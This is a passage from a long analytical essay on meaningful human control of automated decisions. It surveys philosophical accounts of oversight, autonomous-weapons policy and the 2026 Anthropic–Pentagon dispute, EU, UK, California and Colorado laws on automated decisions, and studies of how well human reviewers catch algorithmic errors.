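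They argue that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If the caseworker's office gave her no way of knowing that a suspension was wrong, she was not an effective check on it. By the same reasoning, she was not morally responsible for failing to stop it, even though everyone blames her because she signed. The office therefore can't present her as a safeguard and then blame her for the mistake.

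Because of the fourth condition, the two accounts differ on the commander who launches the unlawful attack. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, she has meaningful human control, but Sterz and colleagues would not call her an effective overseer, because she wants the harm she should be preventing.

Fitting intentions also depend on how an organisation treats its staff. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it if they fear they can't justify the decision. They also describe a recruiter whose job is to find the best candidates and to check the software for unfairness. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper, the recruiter has a reason not to correct it.

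### An officer with twenty seconds

Suppose a welfare officer reviews 180 proposed suspensions an hour, which gives her twenty seconds for each. Her cancel button works, she is well rested and she wants to treat people fairly. In most cases she still lacks epistemic access, because she has time to read the score and a short summary but not the claimant's letter. She may catch an obvious mistake, such as a monthly wage of £900 that someone entered as £9,000. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so her oversight could be adequate for catching typing errors but useless for anything else.

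The office could test whether her review meets the tracking condition by putting pairs of invented files in her queue, identical except that one of each pair includes an undertaker's invoice that explains the deposits. If she approves both suspensions in a pair, the process doesn't respond to a reason that should have changed the result. The tracing condition might still be met, because the manager who set the pace may know what an officer can miss in twenty seconds and accept responsibility for it. The manager would then be responsible for a process that is not under meaningful human control.

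The two accounts suggest different remedies. To make the officer effective, the office has to give her more time, fewer files or better information. To make the process track the right reasons, the office could instead improve the model to take the invoice itself into account, and still give the officer only twenty seconds. Claimants might get good decisions under the second remedy, but the officer's approval would remain a formality.

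### An operator with a veto

If a warship's gun fires automatically at fast incoming objects unless an operator vetoes it within ten seconds, the operator's only role is to stop the gun or let it fire.

Having only ten seconds doesn't by itself make the operator's role empty. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex, and they count this as a real decision. But that person can see the worker, while the operator sees a symbol on a screen. If he can't find out in ten seconds whether the symbol is a missile or an airliner, he can stop the gun but doesn't know enough to decide well whether he should. With much less time, he might not be able to stop it at all.

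Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also consider where the gun is. On the open sea, with no civilian aircraft nearby, almost any fast object heading for the ship is a weapon, so the gun may do what its commander has good reason to want even if the operator never uses the veto. Near an airport it would not, because it can't tell civilian aircraft from weapons. They make a similar point about self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. A city could keep those cars under control by giving cars and cyclists separate lanes.

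*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) proposes systems whose level of autonomy people can raise or lower as conditions change. The ship's crew could let the gun fire by default at sea and require approval for each shot near the coast. Someone would have to notice that conditions had changed and make the switch in time.

Responsibility for the gun may then lie mainly with people other than the operator. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* describes an autonomous strike that kills six non-combatants, after which the public asks only whether the operator had control. It argues that people should also ask about the weapon's developers and the planner who authorised its use in that area. This is fair, but it demands a lot of the planner. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor cited by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, lists what a general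 would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy and explosive power, the likely presence of civilians, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether anyone could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general who only follows the official procedure may not know all of this.

If the veto button were broken, Sterz and colleagues would say that the operator could not oversee the gun at all. In the other account, tracking depends mainly on whether the system's behaviour matches people's reasons and changes with them, and much less on whether people can physically steer it, as *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains. A gun that fired only at missiles might therefore count as controlled even with a broken button. But reasons can change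 after a weapon is switched on, for example if a ceasefire begins or a rescue helicopter approaches. A gun that nobody can stop doesn't respond to those changes, so tracking also requires a working button wherever they are likely.

### A designer who never sees a case

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues instead that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures and training are good enough. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considers whether people could authorise a weapon's actions in advance through a kind of contract, which she calls an advance control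 directive. It would be used especially for operations that are very slow or too fast for a person to follow.

The designer of a welfare system can similarly forbid it to suspend payments to any household with a child under two. But the rule would still let the system stop payments to a claimant who is due to give birth next week, although the designer's reason for the rule clearly applies to her.

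In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) address this problem for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. They distinguish *proximal* reasons, which concern one immediate action, from *distal* reasons, such as plans and values, which cover many actions over a longer time. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly without following its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Human employees learn distal reasons from training and conversation, and a manager can ask them whether they have understood. Baum and colleagues argue that people can't rely on this with an AI agent and must instead write down the rules and values it should follow and when it must hand over to a person. Afterwards, they must inspect what the agent did and revise the instructions.

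The designer doesn't have to watch every action, but in return, like Kiener's lorry driver, she must answer to the people affected even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an opportunity to take precautions. The pregnant claimant could then ask the designer for answers that the officer with twenty seconds can't give.

A designer who never sees any case, even afterwards, does only half of what Baum and colleagues require. She won't learn, for example, that her rule fails pregnant women. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could still trace the system to her, since she may have understood it well when she built it. Sterz and colleagues treat adjusting a system's parameters as part of oversight, so they could count a designer who studies results and changes the rules as an effective overseer of the general risk. They could not count a designer who installs the rules and leaves, because she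 no longer supervises anything.

The demand for continuing supervision seems right here, because tracking depends on how a system would behave in circumstances that may not have arisen yet, and few designers can be sure of that without checking. But good supervisors can't make a whole process trustworthy by themselves. Reviewers with an hour for each file might meet all four conditions, but if the office sent them only a tenth of its suspensions, it could still ignore every letter from claimants in the other cases.

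### One phrase for several aims

Few writers reject meaningful human control as an ideal. The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* found 59 passages that endorsed the concept, 6 that criticised it and 103 that mentioned it without taking a position. One of the critical passages argued that doctors may have to give up such control in some emergencies, when a robot could help the patient by acting alone.

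That conflict between control and the patient's good is an example of a wider objection. Linda Eggert's chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024) has the title "Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'", and Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people who demand such control often fail to say what they want it for. She distinguishes five purposes, each of which puts the human in a different place:

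| Purpose | Where the person belongs |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever testing shows that a person does most to prevent harm |
| Responsibility and accountability | At any stage where the assignment is clear, which could be design, purchase or use |
| Morality and dignity | On most accounts, at the last step before the harm |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Partly among the people affected, who must understand the system well enough to challenge it |
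| Trust in the institution | Where the public can see a person, even if that person changes little |

The purpose of human control also determines what people need to know about the system. A soldier who is in the loop for safety may only need to know when to distrust it, while a prisoner who wants to challenge a parole decision needs to know how it assessed him.

Davidovic leaves open whether reassuring the public is a good reason for human control. In a welfare office it is a poor reason, because a claimant who believes an officer has studied her file is less likely to appeal. A false appearance of control could therefore leave her worse off than an honest statement that a computer made the decision.

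Sterz and colleagues, who were not replying to Davidovic, see no inherent conflict between reducing risk and the other aims. Whether they are right depends on how the human and the system work together. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, an office that replaced the system with officers out of respect for dignity would wrongly suspend twice as many honest people. But if it suspended a payment only when the officer and the system agreed, a human would take part in every suspension, and far fewer honest claimants would lose their money than under the system alone. The office would miss more frauds, but if it accepts that, it can serve both aims. A ship's crew under missile attack has no time to wait for agreement and may have to choose between the aims.

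Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have another answer to the objection, because their definition already varies with the setting. They say, for example, that a care robot should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. This flexibility is also a weakness, since they admit that people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. Someone who believes that dignity requires a human to make every suspension will count that as a relevant reason, so no automatic suspension can satisfy the tracking condition, while someone who cares only about accuracy will say that the same system satisfies it.

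### Autonomous weapons in 2026

Governments have had the same difficulty. Representatives from more than 140 countries attended a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. Human control was a theom from the opening address to the final statement, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. The main UN talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The members gave a group of experts until 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement, and a review conference is due that November. As of early October 2026, there was no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons.

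The United States has long preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its main policy on these weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise such judgement. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise the judgement earlier, when deciding where and how to use the weapon, much as Roorda suggests. The directive also exempts some supervised defences against sudden attacks, such as the warship's gun, from the extra senior review required for other autonomous weapons.

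This difference between judgement and approval mattered in a dispute in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. It declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

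OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The agreement barred using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so that condition alone would not rule out every weapon that fires without such approval.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mainly objected that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. In Davidovic's terms, this is an argument about safety, so more reliable models could eventually resolve it. Asaro's objection would remain, because it applies however accurate the weapon becomes.

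## What the law requires of human involvement

Most laws on automated civilian decisions specify how large a part a machine must play in a decision before the person affected gains certain rights, such as an explanation or a review by a human. A few require an organisation to keep a person involved even if nobody asks for one. These laws rarely use the phrase "meaningful human control".

### Decisions made solely by machine

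Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Suspending a benefit or dismissing a worker qualifies. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A welfare office would normally rely on a law, so a claimant's protection depends largely on the safeguards her country's legislature chose.

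Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, so it doesn't apply if a caseworker takes a real part in them. An office might try to avoid it by hiring a caseworker to approve four hundred suspensions a day. In joint guidelines of 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that organisations can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an officer spends twenty seconds on each file and never reads the claimant's letter, her decisions probably still count as solely automated. But the guidelines set no minimum time for a review, and an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer read a letter or only opened it.

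In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. The court expected Uber to provide the evidence, which mattered a great deal because the drivers had no way of seeing what the employees did.

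### When producing a score is the decision

An organisation might also avoid Article 22 by splitting the decision in two, so that one company computes a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied unfavourable information about them. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

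The court saw that this would leave the applicant with nobody to ask, because the lender that made the decision didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did, could say that it had decided nothing. The court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Suppose a welfare office buys fraud scores from a contractor, and its caseworkers suspend payments to nearly everyone who scores above 0.9. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the contractor's scoring could count as the automated decision even though a caseworker signs every suspension. It is less clear whether the scoring would count if the office ran the model itself, because the claimant could then question the same body that stopped her payment.

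The court didn't specify how strongly a decision must draw on a score to meet this test. The German court that referred the case had reported that lenders almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was poor. An office whose caseworkers rejected one recommendation in ten could argue that it relied less on the score, but it could easily produce that figure by telling them to reject a few recommendations to suspend very small payments each week. A better test would examine what caseworkers do in serious cases when the file contradicts the score.

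The court added to these rights in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. This procedure was not available to Loomis when he wanted to test his risk scores.

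### Europe hesitates and Britain loosens the rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new version would replace the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present, an employer with enough staff to read job applications has difficulty arguing that it needs a machine to reject them, but under the proposal, having the staff would no longer weaken that argument.

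Member governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, appear to have resisted the changes to Article 22. The Council's first draft compromise seemed to drop them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital-rights groups. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. SCL's summary of it lists changes to the rules on research, sensitive data and breach notices but none to Article 22, and the GDPR section of Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) doesn't mention the article either. This suggests that the Council wants to keep the present wording, though the summaries may have left out a change.

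The European Parliament had not adopted a position by then, and talks can't start until it does, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported the next day. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

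Britain has already loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, an organisation may generally let a machine make significant decisions. But it must tell people about those decisions and let them make their case, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses health records or other sensitive data, as decisions about disability benefit often do.

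A British welfare office could therefore suspend many payments automatically and involve a person only when a claimant asks. This protects only the people who ask, and in the earlier example most honest claimants never appealed.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. It doesn't define "meaningful", though it makes the extent of profiling a relevant factor and lets ministers specify which cases count. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, had already partly explained the term in its guidance on AI, saying that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the input data and any other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

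An older British law has let a computer make benefit decisions since 1998, as long as an official is responsible for its operation. That official doesn't have to look at any claim, so the person who answers for the system may know nothing about a given claimant's case.

### Technology that replaces human judgement

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including dismissals, must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover larger private businesses, such as a big warehouse company, but not government bodies, such as a welfare office.

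The regulations treat technology as substantially replacing human decision-making if a business uses its output without human involvement. They then set a three-part test of what involvement requires. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

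Suppose a warehouse's software gives a worker a performance score of 23 out of 100 and recommends dismissing her. A manager who knows that broken scanners lower the scores, reads the supervisor's notes and can refuse the recommendation passes the test, but one who sees only the worker's name and an approval button does not.

If the manager fails the test for human involvement, the company must tell the worker before it uses the technology on her, explain on request how it reached the decision, and usually let her opt out. It does not have to offer an opt-out if she can appeal to a qualified person with the power to overturn the decision. If the manager passes, these rules give her none of these protections, even if the score was the main reason for her dismissal. Earlier drafts also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator narrowed them.

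This gives the company a good reason to have its managers conduct real reviews, but also a reason to merely create the appearance of them. Two of the three parts are easy to document. The company can train its managers for an afternoon to read the scores and write into their contracts that they may reject a recommendation. The worker's protection comes from the remaining part, analysis, and the regulations don't specify how much is enough. For example, a record that the manager had the worker's file open for four minutes would not show whether he thought about it.

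The test also doesn't require the manager to have enough time and energy for the job or to want to treat the worker fairly, though Sterz and colleagues consider both conditions necessary for effective oversight. A manager whose bonus depends on how many people he dismisses could pass the test.

### Outputs that influence a decision

Colorado's new law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers far more decisions. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law has no general exemption for decisions that a human reviews. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company x.AI delays it.

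The warehouse dismissal shows how much depends on the trigger:

| How the dismissal happens | GDPR Article 22 | California's privacy regulations | Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software scores the worker and sends the letter | Applies | Apply | Applies |
| A manager clicks "approve" without opening her file | Applies, if a court recognises that the click was a token gesture | Apply | Applies |
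| A manager studies the score and her file, then dismisses her | Usually doesn't apply | Don't apply | Applies, if the score affected the outcome |

Colorado's approach gives the worker an important advantage because she doesn't have to prove that a manager failed to think carefully. She has rights as long as the score mattered to the decision. The employer must give notice that it uses such a system, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within thirty days of the dismissal, the employer must describe in plain language what part the system played. She can then ask how to correct wrong personal data and request a "meaningful human review" of the decision.

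The law defines that review in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. She must also know the system's purpose, its limits and the main factors that produced the output, and she must not "default to the system output". The last requirement bans rubber-stamping, but it is hard to enforce because a reviewer who agrees with the system 98% of the time may be deferring to it, or the system may be very good. An employer could find out which by testing her with invented files, as the welfare office could, but the law doesn't require it to.

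The employer also has a way to avoid the review, because it only has to offer one "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law doesn't define. A company that rejects 50,000 job applicants a year could argue that reviewing even a tenth of the rejections would cost too much, although having so many automated rejections is a reason to want a check. The right to correct data also doesn't cover predictions and scores. A worker could have a wrong absence record corrected, but she would need the human review to challenge a low score based on correct records.

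Employers may dispute whether the law applies. It does so only if the system's output affects the outcome, so a manager could claim, as Loomis's judge did, that he would have made the same decision without the score. The state's attorney general may write rules that presume influence in certain situations, which would help workers, since they can't disprove a manager's claim about his own reasoning. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the law gives workers no new right to sue. Before enforcing them, he must generally give a company sixty days to correct any violation he thinks can be corrected.

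The law might not apply when a welfare office suspects fraud. It covers public benefits, including decisions on eligibility, but excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, including "reporting controls required under state or federal law". It is unclear whether "required under state or federal law" limits the whole exclusion or only reporting controls. If it limits only reporting controls, the office might have to explain a model that decides who qualifies for a benefit but not a model that suspends the same benefit for suspected fraud. The office would then have a reason to describe as many of its models as possible as fraud tools. The law also defines the organisation that uses a system as a person "doing business in Colorado", so it is arguable whether a government department counts.

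When a decision illegally discriminates, Colorado law holds the company that built the system and the company that used it each responsible for its share of the fault. Neither is liable for the whole amount unless existing law already makes it so. A worker may therefore have to pursue both companies. Britain's Compensation Act spared people with mesothelioma this difficulty. Colorado also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a software supplier can't use its contract to shift all the blame to its customers.

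### Duties to keep a human involved

The laws above mostly let an organisation automate a decision if it accepts certain duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for all high-risk AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, and systems that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal.

The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Depending on what is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

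- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 then requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

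Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each decision, so an office can comply by having a human on the loop. The exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing and border control are exempt from this requirement.

Article 14 doesn't specify how many cases one person may oversee. The caseworker who had time to review only 96 of 3,000 pending suspensions could have every ability the article lists. An office could train her for a day, warn her about automation bias and show her the stop button, and nearly 97% of the suspensions would still go unread. Judging whether she would catch the errors in the files she did read requires evidence about how people review machines' work.

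An office can therefore comply with the AI Act but breach the GDPR. If no national law authorised its automatic suspensions, having a trained supervisor oversee them might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act but not Article 22 of the GDPR.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Hyperight's *EU AI Act Update* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as a benefits model, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. SCL notes that the EU adopted the amending law on 29 June 2026.

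California has imposed a narrower duty on employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system when deciding to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that "primarily relies" on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output to make the decision.

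That last rule gives the reviewer real power, but corroboration is very easy because the Act lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse's scanner fails for half of every shift, so the log shows a worker handling 40 parcels an hour when she handles 80. The software recommends dismissal. The reviewer opens the log, sees 40 and confirms the recommendation. The reviewer has checked that the software read the log correctly, but not whether the log was right. A supervisor could have quickly explained the scanner problem. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", but the final text dropped this requirement.

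The easy standard also weakens the ban on relying solely on a machine. An employer that has someone check the log can argue that it no longer relies solely on the software, and the same check may satisfy the duty to corroborate.

The Act doesn't define "primarily relies", as the National Law Review points out. An employer that calls the score one factor among many avoids both the duty to corroborate it and a duty to notify the worker. The notice would tell the worker that the employer relied primarily on a system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. Without it, she may never learn that she has grounds to complain.

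If a case does reach a court or the state's Labor Commissioner, and someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This burden of proof helps her and is probably the Act's most useful provision, because the employer holds nearly all the evidence. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, which may be less than a proper investigation costs, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and court orders.

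The Act may not protect people like Uber's drivers. An earlier version also covered "deactivation", the closing of a worker's account on a platform. The final rules mention only discipline and termination, and they apply to employees, while California generally classifies app-based drivers as independent contractors. The word "deactivation" still appears in the provision on the burden of proof, although the Act's main rules don't mention it.

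California's privacy regulations also apply to employers that are large enough. The reviewer who only opened the scanner log might satisfy the No Robo Bosses Act, but she would probably fail their three-part test, which requires her to analyse any other relevant information. The worker would then have the rights that the regulations give to people subject to automated decisions made without human involvement, even though a human had corroborated the dismissal.

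## How well human reviewers catch a system's errors

An employer or a welfare office can meet most of these legal requirements by giving a trained reviewer the authority to reject a system's output. That doesn't guarantee better decisions, because the reviewer will correct some of the system's errors but also overturn some decisions that were right.

### When review reduces errors

Let e be the share of cases that the system gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and o the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Per case, she removes e × d errors on average and adds (1 − e) × o. Review therefore lowers the total number of errors only if

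e × d > (1 − e) × o.

Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions fixes 150 errors but introduces 190 new ones, raising the total to 540. To break even, she would have to catch 190 of the original errors, or 38%.

A reviewer's task gets harder as the system improves. If a system made 10,000 decisions and got 1% of them wrong, a reviewer who wrongly overturned 2% of the correct decisions would introduce 198 errors. Even if she caught all 100 of the system's errors, the final decisions would be less accurate than if no one had reviewed them.

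The formula counts all errors as equally bad, but the welfare office doesn't. Suppose it still considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a missed fraud, and the 10,000 decisions are all proposed suspensions. The reviewer then prevents 150 wrongful suspensions, with a weight of 1,350, and lets through 190 frauds, with a weight of 190. She would break even by catching about 4% of the errors. If the 10,000 decisions are instead all to keep paying, she suspends 190 honest people, with a weight of 1,710, and even catching all 500 missed frauds, with a weight of 500, would not make up for that. An office with a reviewer like this should let her cancel suspensions but not start them.

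The rate at which she disagrees with the system reveals little about how good she is. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The reviewer in the example overturns 340 decisions out of 10,000. Two other reviewers could overturn exactly as many with very different results:

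| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturns only wrong decisions | 340 | 0 | 160 |
| Reviewer in the example | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| Picks 340 files at random | 17 | 323 | 806 |

All three reviewers agree with the system 96.6% of the time. An office that required its staff to make a set number of overrides would risk getting more reviewers like the third. To measure d and o, the office has to know the right answer in at least some cases, either by planting invented files or by thoroughly investigating a random sample of real ones.

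### Following the machine and ignoring it

A reviewer who rubber-stamps everything costs money without changing any decision, right or wrong. More often, reviewers show automation bias, which means they look at the case but give the machine's answer too much weight.

Green's explanation of the concept draws partly on a 1999 paper by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues. People make *omission errors* when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and *commission errors* when they follow incorrect advice although other evidence contradicts it. A caseworker who suspends a payment on the system's advice, despite the undertaker's invoice in the file, makes a commission error. If she notices an undeclared payslip but does nothing because the model scored the claim at 0.3, she makes an omission error.

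The AI Act requires that overseers be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but awareness helps only a little. Green reports that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. In some experiments, explaining the system's recommendations led people to trust wrong ones more. London police officers who were supposed to check matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

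People can also trust a system too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people stop using a system's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when the evidence clearly shows that it predicts better than they do. Automation bias makes reviewers miss more of a system's errors, while algorithm aversion makes them overturn more of its correct decisions. Warning staff too strongly about one could easily produce the other.

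### Experiments on people and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person received the AI's output and made the final decision, much as a welfare reviewer does. To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result in standard deviations:

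| What they compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

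The AI usually helped the people, but people who were less accurate than the AI on their own usually made its results worse. One set of experiments in the collection kept the AI's accuracy, the type of participants and the screen the same across several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was to identify birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With the hotel reviews, people replaced the AI's correct answers with wrong ones more often than they corrected its mistakes. With the birds, they corrected far more answers than they spoiled.

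Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible but bad for human oversight, because organisations usually adopt a system when it outperforms their staff. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, though designers often add both to help reviewers.

The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, many of the participants were crowdworkers or students, and the AI systems are now old. The losses came where the AI already outperformed people, and newer systems are better at many of these tasks, so losses should be more common now if the pattern still holds.

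### Judges who overruled a risk score

Professionals deciding real cases might do better than crowdworkers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city who handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. A simple points-based algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges could overrule it for any reason. They overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

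A judge who overrules the algorithm may simply be stricter or more lenient than it is. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, they relied on differences between judges who saw similar defendants.

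On average, the judges' overrides increased the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overruled the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor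 of misconduct.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a professional's overrides improve decisions. But it comes from one city, where the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A caseworker who must also consider hardship has more to add to a risk score, which leaves hardship out.

### Child-protection workers who resisted bad scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that reviewers did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the family's official records. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would end up in care, it marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A fault then made the tool read some of the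 records as zeros, so it showed wrong scores until the county found the fault.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score at the same rate. Investigators later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that the workers had chosen well.

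They were worse at rejecting false alarms. They investigated 66% of the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. But they were clearly not rubber-stamping the tool's decisions, since they declined to investigate a third of the marked reports even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

The fault made this an unusually easy test, because the workers could still see the correct records and had heard the caller's account. De-Arteaga and colleagues also defined an error as a difference between the displayed score and the score the tool should have calculated. Their results show that people can notice errors caused by incorrect data, but don't show that people can notice wrong predictions made from correct data, which is what the bail judges had to do.

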